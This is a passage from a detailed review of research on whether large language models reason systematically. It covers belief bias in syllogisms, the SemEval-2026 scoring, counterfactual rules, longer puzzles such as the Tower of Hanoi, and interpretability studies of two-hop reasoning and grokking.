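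The effect also extends beyond syllogisms about categories. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested inferences about obligation and about knowledge, such as whether something obligatory is also permitted. Some premises agreed with common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), some contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used invented words. The models showed content effects in both areas. On the study's syllogisms, though, difficulty depended more on the presence of a "not" than on whether the argument was valid.

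### What the effect implies about reasoning

Some critics take content effects to mean that language models don't reason formally at all. A system that applied a formal rule would treat the argument about eagles the same way as the one about Luna. But when Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, its accuracy on valid arguments was 39 points lower if the conclusion was false, and no rule of logic explains that difference. This objection resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a mind uses a single operation for all inferences of the same form.

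The usual reply is that people show the same effect and can still reason. Participants in the 1983 study accepted most of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions, yet people also prove theorems and find flaws in arguments they agree with. An influential theory in psychology attributes this to two modes of thought, a fast, intuitive mode that content can sway and a slower, deliberate mode that can analyse an argument. The improvement when models write out their steps looks similar to a switch from the first mode to the second.

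This reply shows that a content effect doesn't rule out reasoning, but it doesn't show that models can reason. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human mistakes without the human ability to reason.

The accuracies in the table are better evidence. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it accepted all of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 32.5% of the invalid ones. When the conclusions were unbelievable, it accepted 61% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones. Validity therefore changed its acceptance rate by 63 points on average, and believability changed it by 35. For the people in 1983, validity changed the rate by 32 points and believability by 47. The model's direct answers depended more on form than on belief, so it did not ignore form. It may still have judged form by recognising common patterns instead of following a procedure that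 works for any argument.

The comparison with people matters much less for control. A user who asks what follows from a supposition needs the right answer, even though many people would also get it wrong.

### The SemEval-2026 competition

In early 2026, Task 11 of SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, addressed this problem. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, split about equally among the four kinds, and entrants had to judge whether new arguments were valid. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Other parts of the contest added irrelevant premises, used 12 languages, or did both.

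The main English test had 191 syllogisms, according to Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Its ranking used this score, with accuracy and content effect both in percentage points:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The competition's content effect differs from the one that Bertolazzi and colleagues used. It averages the sizes of four differences in accuracy, ignoring their signs:

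- believable and unbelievable, among valid arguments
- believable and unbelievable, among invalid arguments
- valid and invalid, among believable conclusions
- valid and invalid, among unbelievable conclusions.

One entry had an accuracy of 99.48% and a content effect of 1.06, which fits a single error. Suppose the error was among 47 arguments of one kind. Accuracy is then 46/47, or 97.87%, on that kind and 100% on the other three. Two of the four differences are 2.13 points and the others are zero, so the content effect is 1.06. The divisor is 1 + ln(2.06), or about 1.72, and the score falls from a possible 100 to 57.7.

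Another entry was only 97.91% accurate but scored 95.81. Its results are consistent with four errors, one in each kind of argument, which would leave the four accuracies almost equal. An entry could therefore make four times as many mistakes as another and score 38 points higher.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how much content effect appears by chance. For a model that is right with the same probability *a* on all four kinds, with *N* arguments of each kind, the expected value is about

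200 √(*a*(1 − *a*) / π*N*).

With *a* = 0.98 and *N* = 48, this gives 2.3 points, enough to cut the score to less than half the maximum. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the competition entries with simulated unbiased models, only four entries had a content effect that chance could not explain. The ranking of the accurate systems is therefore very little evidence of which of them was least influenced by belief.

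The measure also penalises a model that gives one answer too often, regardless of content. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five classifiers, built on Llama 4 and Qwen3 models, vote on each of the 960 training syllogisms. The group correctly classified 95.9% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 96.0% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 90.2% and 91.9%. Believability made almost no difference, but the group accepted too many arguments, and its content effect was 3.39.

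### How the entries did

At least nine of the 35 ranked entries in the main English test had perfect scores. Some used a language model to put each argument into a standard form and a separate program to check it. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, in which the program looks up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones.

Shaikh and colleagues got a perfect score without such a program. They fine-tuned a small network called mDeBERTa on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of which came from a generator that covered all 256 possible forms and sometimes used nonsense terms. They also designed a training penalty for content effects, but a version without it also got a perfect score in this part of the contest, so the training examples were enough. Learning to recognise the 24 valid forms out of 256 is a useful but narrow skill. The team's accuracy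 was 89.06% on the version with irrelevant premises in 12 languages.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also removed the content from training examples, replacing real-world terms with abstract placeholders. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on these examples, reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. Abi Akl and colleagues fine-tuned the older Flan-T5-large on the organisers' syllogisms, without placeholders, and it reached 90.05% with a content effect of 9.57. The models differ too much for this comparison to show how much the placeholders helped.

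Two teams tested general-purpose reasoning models without any such training. Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning, to judge 500 of the training syllogisms. It got 84.17% right, with a content effect of 14.67. Their formula predicts an effect of only about 4 for an unbiased model with the same accuracy. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, gave the test to Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 98.43%, with a content effect of 2.13. An unbiased model that accurate would show an effect of about 2 on a test of this size, so the result gives no evidence that belief influenced Gemini's answers.

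Muhamad and colleagues nevertheless attribute some of Gemini's few errors to belief. In one, the premises are that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. The test marks this argument as invalid, but Gemini accepted it. The competition assumes that every category has members, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, and Gemini's answer was correct by ordinary logic. The argument fails only as a textbook syllogism, in which both premises have to contribute a term to the conclusion.

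Kartáč and colleagues found other doubtful answers in the data. Their system, which passed the arguments to a theorem prover, made 21 apparent errors on the 500 training syllogisms, but 10 came from wrong labels. The organisers seem to have corrected such labels in the test set, though disputed cases like the one about bikes remained. At 98% accuracy, the remaining errors may be due as much to problems with the test as to the model.

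Written reasoning steps did not always help in the competition. When Akinfaderin and Diallo gave Llama 4 Maverick worked examples, its content effect was 3.83 if the examples had no reasoning steps and 10.11 if they did. But they used only 200 syllogisms. With so few, even an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would have an average content effect of 5.7, so chance may account for much of the difference. In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) instead used steps that follow a fixed logical scheme, which raised accuracy and substantially reduced the content effect in both large and small models.

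Gemini 3 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. Prior beliefs probably don't often mislead them on arguments this short. Longer tasks, in which a model has to keep following an unfamiliar rule, are a harder test of control.

### Rules that contradict training

A false premise requires a model to set aside one fact. Researchers can also change the meaning of a symbol or the rules of a procedure that appears many times in the model's training data. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), which pairs familiar tasks with counterfactual versions. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries a one, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Other tasks changed the starting positions of chess pieces, or numbered the items in a programming language's lists from one instead of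 zero.

GPT-4 and the other models tested did better than guessing on many of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. The procedure for carrying is the same in every base, so a model that had learned it in general form should have lost little accuracy. People would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, so, as with belief bias, the size of the drop is more informative than its existence.

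Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, applied the idea to computer programs. They gave 11 models a program in a small version of the language C, along with a complete set of formal rules for executing it. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols. For example, "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". Suppose *x* is 5 and the program replaces *x* with *x* + 2 if *x* < 3. Under the usual rules, *x* stays 5, but under the swapped rules, the condition holds because 5 is greater than 3, so *x* becomes 5 minus 2, or 3.

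Another condition replaced the familiar symbols with ones from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever appears in modern text. The model then had no learned associations to override, but it also could not rely on familiar symbols. Like nonsense words in a syllogism, this condition can separate the difficulty of an unfamiliar rule from that of one that contradicts prior knowledge.

The models had to predict the final values of the variables, name the rules that apply to a statement, and write out the whole execution step by step. The programs came in three sets of about 165 each. The median program had 19 lines in the human-written set, 106 in the set translated from C++ by a language model, and 794 in the randomly generated set. In the human-written set, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, so that models could not infer what a program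 did from a name like "maxIter".

Under the usual rules, models predicted the final values with up to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. Most models never got a long execution completely right, and the best did so only 35% of the time. *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a November 2026 notice from CosmicAI, an institute involved in the research, reports that only Gemini 2.5 Pro did reliably well on all three tasks. Even that model failed on programs with nested loops and other complex structure.

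Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what symbols usually mean instead of the rules they are given. The swapped symbols test this, but the long programs also test whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without error. A model may fail at that even with ordinary rules. The drop of 40 to 60 points includes both difficulties, so it overstates the effect of contradiction alone.

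Some members of the team have since designed a simpler task. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a model only has to predict whether a program will finish or stop with an error and, if it stops with an error, which rule the program broke. Most models failed the earlier, harder tasks, so an easier one can show more precisely where models begin to follow the supplied rules.

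The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have been better at following stipulated rules in short problems. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes in the main test by Bao and colleagues, where the prompt specified which convention to use for interpreting "not". However, those conventions are established in logic, and following them doesn't require a model to treat a plus sign as a minus sign through hundreds of steps.

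## Tests with longer, reworded or repeated problems

A model may follow an unfamiliar premise in a three-line argument and still go wrong when the argument runs to thirty lines or is reworded. Anyone who knows that mammals have belly buttons can apply the rule to a whale called Moby or a bat called Stella, whether the rule comes before or after the fact. Changing the names or the order should therefore not make a model less accurate, and it should give the same answer each time it gets the same question. Some loss of accuracy is reasonable on longer problems, because each extra step gives models and people another chance to make a mistake. For these problems, the useful evidence is how steeply accuracy falls and what kind of errors the model makes.

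The RuleTaker and SimpleLogic experiments measured the effect of length on models fine-tuned for one task. Most of the tests below use general-purpose models.

### Multiplication and logic grids

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem of adjustable size. The first was multiplication of numbers with up to five digits. The second was the logic grid, or Einstein's puzzle, which gives written clues for working out which owner, pet and so on belong to each house in a row. The third was to pick numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two that are next to each other.

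Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. ChatGPT correctly answered 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications and GPT-4 answered 59%, although the schoolbook method is the same for three-digit numbers as for two-digit ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training examples that showed every intermediate step did not change this. Some networks suddenly start to generalise after very long training, so the team also kept training on multiplication well past the point where accuracy had levelled off. Two such runs cost $90,000 and did not improve results on larger numbers.

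Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to pieces in their training data. Consistent with this, the partial calculations behind correct answers had occurred in the training data more often than those behind wrong ones. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size missing from the training set, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one mistake. These results are good evidence about GPT-3 trained to imitate worked solutions, but much weaker evidence about later models, which learn by reinforcement to look for their own mistakes.

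### Compounding error

The same study gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but real errors are seldom independent. If a model makes ten mistakes across ten problems of 100 steps each, 99% of its steps are right. But if only one problem needs a kind of step the model can't do, all ten mistakes may fall in that problem. The model then solves 90% of the problems, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent.

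Models can also go back and correct themselves. A second result by Dziri and colleagues allows for this. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and *c* the largest chance that a step taken from a wrong intermediate result leads back to a right one. The chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

and for long problems this limit settles at *c*/(*c* + ε). Dziri and colleagues had lucky recoveries in mind, so they took *c* to be much smaller than ε, which makes the limit almost zero. A model that rereads its work and repairs it has a much larger *c*. With ε at 1%, the limit settles at 90% if *c* is 9%, and at 98% if *c* is 50%, however long the problem is. So the mathematics does not show that long reasoning must fail. The outcome depends on how well a model checks itself, which only experiments can measure.

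### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 different sets of names and numbers, so the details changed but the steps needed to solve the problem stayed the same. They tested 25 models, which wrote out their steps.

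They also made the questions longer by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which leaves $18.

The last version adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

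The table gives accuracy in percent. The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
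| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The first change is the purest test of systematicity, but its results are the least clear. GPT-4o's score did not drop, while most of the other models scored somewhat lower than on the original questions, perhaps because those questions were in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the comparison uses only 100 original questions, and critics have argued that the drop is not statistically significant in a test that accounts for this small sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this conclusion follows from the critics' assumptions.

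They also cite the spread in scores across the 50 sets, more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, as a sign of fragile reasoning. Chance alone would produce about as much spread. If a model had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the study reports 3 for Gemma. The spread therefore shows that Gemma often makes mistakes, but not that particular names or numbers cause them.

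Extra clauses had a much larger effect on the small models. Fine-tuning a Phi model on 10,000 questions with one extra clause slightly improved its performance on those questions but worsened it on questions with two. But o1-preview scored 94.0% even with two extra clauses, so this particular weakness had almost disappeared in the best model of 2024.

The irrelevant remark lowered the score of every model in the table. Some of the questions are debatable, since a pupil may fairly assume that a teacher mentions the small kiwis for a reason, but others are clear. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what the buyer should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The stronger models hardly improved after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with other numbers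 and without the remark, although some weaker ones did much better.

In 2024, even the best models often failed to ignore irrelevant details. These scores do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 make the same mistake.

### Wording and the order of premises

Reordering the premises also leaves the logic of a problem unchanged, but it affected the three open-weight models that Bao and colleagues tested. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) groups order effects with other robustness failures, in which minor variations in a task change performance. Models also give different answers to logically equivalent prompts that are phrased differently. They put too much weight on whatever comes early in a prompt, and a prompt's length and irrelevant information can mislead them.

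Song and colleagues trace these effects to three sources. Models pick up human biases from the text used in pre-training. Later training often rewards answers that people like, and the raters have their own biases. The third source is the network's design, in which each token can use only earlier ones, so the order of the premises changes how the network processes them. If a prompt states that mammals have belly buttons and then that a whale is a mammal, the network processes the rule before it has any information about whales. In the opposite order, it can connect the two while it reads the rule. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate the premises in any order it needs, which should weaken the effect of premise order.

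The survey reports that when a prompt gives a value and later updates it, the earlier value interferes with a model's recall of the newer one far more than it does with a person's. A user who corrects a fact twice in one conversation may therefore get an answer based on an outdated version. The survey also reports that biases reduced in one setting often return in another.

The survey shows that the failures are varied, but it does not show how common they are, because it collects studies that found failures. Many of those studies tested models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini.

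### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple, four of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published the best-known test of length, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules, and had a program check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

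The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with ordinary versions that did not reason at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. The accuracy of both fell to zero on large puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models' accuracy reached zero, these models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

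When the prompt included the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same number of disks. The type of puzzle mattered as well as its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, typically breaking a rule by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had few examples to learn from because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They conclude that the models' problem-solving abilities do not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

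In the Tower of Hanoi, a small and steady error rate would look much like a "collapse", a word that suggests something in the model breaks at a certain size. This is because one wrong move spoils the whole answer and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution if every move has the same independent chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
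|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Eight disks require 255 moves and nine require 511. If the error rate per move stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 18.2% to about 3%, and at that rate all 25 attempts could easily fail.

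A steady error rate does not explain all of the study's results. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve it failed before the fiftieth move, although the procedure is the same. Random token selection does not fully explain the errors either. R1 normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When the researchers made it always pick the most probable token, it did slightly worse and collapsed at eight disks.

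### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The most widely discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It was written largely by the model Claude Opus and made three main objections.

The most damaging criticism is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with four or more pairs, but a boat that size can't solve puzzles with six or more. The models got zero for failing to solve these, so all the results for those sizes are invalid.

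Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. One model had listed some moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Most of the models failed before nine disks, and the answer for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. The limit itself therefore can't explain the collapse. Lawsen accepts this, and argues instead that models misjudge how much room they have or choose to stop. That may explain some of the failures and the shorter reasoning, but not the illegal moves in the middle of a list.

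Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has far too many moves (32,767) to write out. The programs were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models had learned the procedure. But Shojaee and colleagues had already put the procedure in the prompt, and the models still could not carry it out move by move. The program for this puzzle is also a standard textbook example. For a user with a computer, a correct program is as good as a list of moves, and a system that writes and runs one does not have to write out the moves itself.

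A third team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request where the last one had ended. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks, which the researchers take as evidence of a limit in its reasoning as well as its output. But the other source of difficulty remains, since eight disks still require 255 correct moves in total. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse, starting at four disks. In most of these conversations they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

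When River Crossing was limited to solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs nearly 200 moves. The solution repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the size of the puzzle is not what makes it hard.

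Some of the original findings still hold. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred steps of a known procedure by hand, even when they were given the procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which is solvable. In both cases the models failed to apply given rules, much like the failures in long program executions with swapped symbols. But the evidence does not support the larger claim that reasoning models meet a barrier at a certain complexity. Half of the River Crossing evidence came from impossible puzzles, Gemini solved a 200-move version, and small error rates produce most of the sharp drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi.

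### Computer-checked proofs

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple results with two later successes. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem "in one shot". *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalization, in the language Lean 4, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions connected with prime numbers.

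Lean is a program that checks each inference in a proof and accepts the proof only if all of them follow by fixed rules. One invalid step causes Lean to reject even a long proof, just as one illegal move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution. The language models could not have copied these proofs from training data, because the problems were open. The proofs therefore rule out the strong reading of the earlier studies, that language models can only match patterns from training and must make mistakes in long exact deductions.

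Published proofs don't show how reliable a model is on a single attempt, because people publish the proofs that worked. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts and Lean rejects the rest. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of having at least one valid proof to publish is 99.3%, but a user who asks the same model once will almost certainly get a wrong proof. The "one shot" of May 2026 is evidence that the model didn't need many attempts at that problem, but one problem isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

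The checker also identifies the step that fails, so the model can repair that step and continue. This makes *c* large in the earlier formula. Few everyday questions come with such a checker. A program can certify that a model has applied every consequence of a user's correction only if someone first translates the facts and the question into a formal language, and that translation can be wrong.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

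Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures failures that a list of successes leaves out. Kelly and colleagues wrote its 544 questions, which most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve simple arithmetic, manipulating symbols by a rule, or following instructions about what an answer may not contain.

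The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main score is the share of families in which a model answers every version correctly in every repeated run. It therefore combines two of the demands on a systematic reasoner, giving the same answer to the same question and showing the same skill when details change.

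The table gives the results for the best five of the 18 models tested.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single answers right | 96% to 98% |
| Families with at least one success in repeated tries | 100% |
| Families right every time | 80.5% to 92.4% |

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model at 92.4% was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon third. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

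Each of the top five succeeded at least once in every family, so none lacked an ability that a whole family required, but they did not use these abilities consistently. Repeating problems, like lengthening them, makes small error rates visible. If each answer has a 98% chance of being correct, four independent answers are all correct 92% of the time, and sixteen only 72%.

The exam includes only easy questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. Astra's reliability on easy questions in general must therefore be higher than the 92.4% it scored on this exam. Astra failed on 7.6% of the families, or about ten of the 136.

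Most of the failures also had little to do with reasoning. Errors of visual perception, such as misreading the colour of a letter, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with these than with text and symbols. Only eight families test the manipulation of symbols by rule, and two test cause and effect or hypothetical situations, so the exam gives only a rough idea of how often a leading model makes a mistake in a short inference. Kelly and colleagues also limited it to single questions, so it doesn't test whether a model can apply a user's rule many times during a long task.

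## Evidence from inside the network

When a model names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the answer alone doesn't show whether it identified John Lennon first. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can investigate this by recording the numbers the network computes. Most studies of reasoning inside networks either read or replace hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a transformer holds for each token after each layer.

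### Reading and replacing hidden states

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's states into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer, and if "Lennon" gets the highest probability, the state probably encodes Lennon. A newer method, Patchscopes, uses a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in a placeholder. It replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one being studied, and the model continues the text, perhaps with a description of John Lennon. Both methods can show that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it.

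Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on two prompts and save a hidden state from the second run. They then rerun the first prompt, insert the saved state at the matching place, and let the remaining layers run. Suppose the first prompt asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and the second asks the same about "Thriller". If the patched model names a spouse of Michael Jackson, the inserted state carried the performer's identity. Related experiments block attention between two tokens or switch off part of the network. All these experiments show what affects the answer on the prompts tested, but the network may have other routes to the same answer, and an artificial state can cause behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

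### A two-hop question, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters process two-hop questions. They generated 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a question involving a song's performer, for example, if the model still answered it correctly without the song's name or without the words "the performer of". They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering both single hops correctly.

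In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity, John Lennon, first appears at the word "Imagine". Across prompts of this kind, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the equivalent position in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right, and almost always in the early layers. The middle layers carry information from there to the last word, "is", where the answer appears later. When the model answered correctly, Patchscopes detected the answer at the last word in 71% to 86% of cases, and it may have missed the answer in the rest.

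The table gives the average layer at which each event first became detectable in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answered incorrectly, information tended to leave "Imagine" before the bridge entity was readable there. Part of this difference between right and wrong answers may come from the measurement. One test of whether information had passed was to block attention and check whether the output changed. For right answers, the change had to make the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change counted, which is easier to produce.

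Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. They tested this with "back-patching", which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word and runs the model from there, giving it another chance to use its early layers. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 possible pairs of layers, so some of these successes may be luck. The method also can't be used to answer new questions, because identifying which pair worked requires knowing the right answer.

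Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar route in Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found activity representing Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route, so a model can reason and use a shortcut on the same question.

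Another swap provides good evidence that the bridge entity is a reusable part of the model's computation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 27B puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the answer is Ottawa, the capital of the country that contains Oshawa. No prompt named a country. The researchers took the output of two neighbouring attention heads from a puzzle that linked universities to telephone calling codes and inserted it into a puzzle that linked cities to capitals. If that output carries the country, inserting it from a puzzle about Switzerland should make the model answer "Bern", which was the answer to neither puzzle. The capital of the inserted country ranked first among the model's predictions more than 40% of the time and in the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the swap, it typically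 ranked in the hundreds or thousands. A direct association between a university and its calling code could not have this effect.

### Grokking

Small networks trained on invented facts show how such a two-step route develops. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. The facts had the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training set also included many two-hop facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which the researchers built from only 95% of the single facts. The other 5% appeared in training only on their own.

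After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned more than 99% of its training set but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of facts from the 95%. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". On combinations of facts from the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

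Patching and the logit lens showed that the network at first mostly linked "Barack, wife, birth year" directly to 1964. After grokking, the lower five layers retrieved Barack's wife, Michelle, and the upper layers used that result to retrieve her birth year, 1964.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the number of facts each method has to store. One of their training sets had 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact available for combination, or 273,600 in all. A network that memorises everything has to store these and the 40,000 single facts. A network that combines facts needs one copy of the single facts in its lower layers and at most one more in its upper layers, so it stores at most 80,000 in total. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the parameters and so favours the method that needs less storage. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking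 faster.

A higher proportion of two-hop facts also sped up generalisation. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the network scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding more entities and facts in the same proportions did not have this effect.

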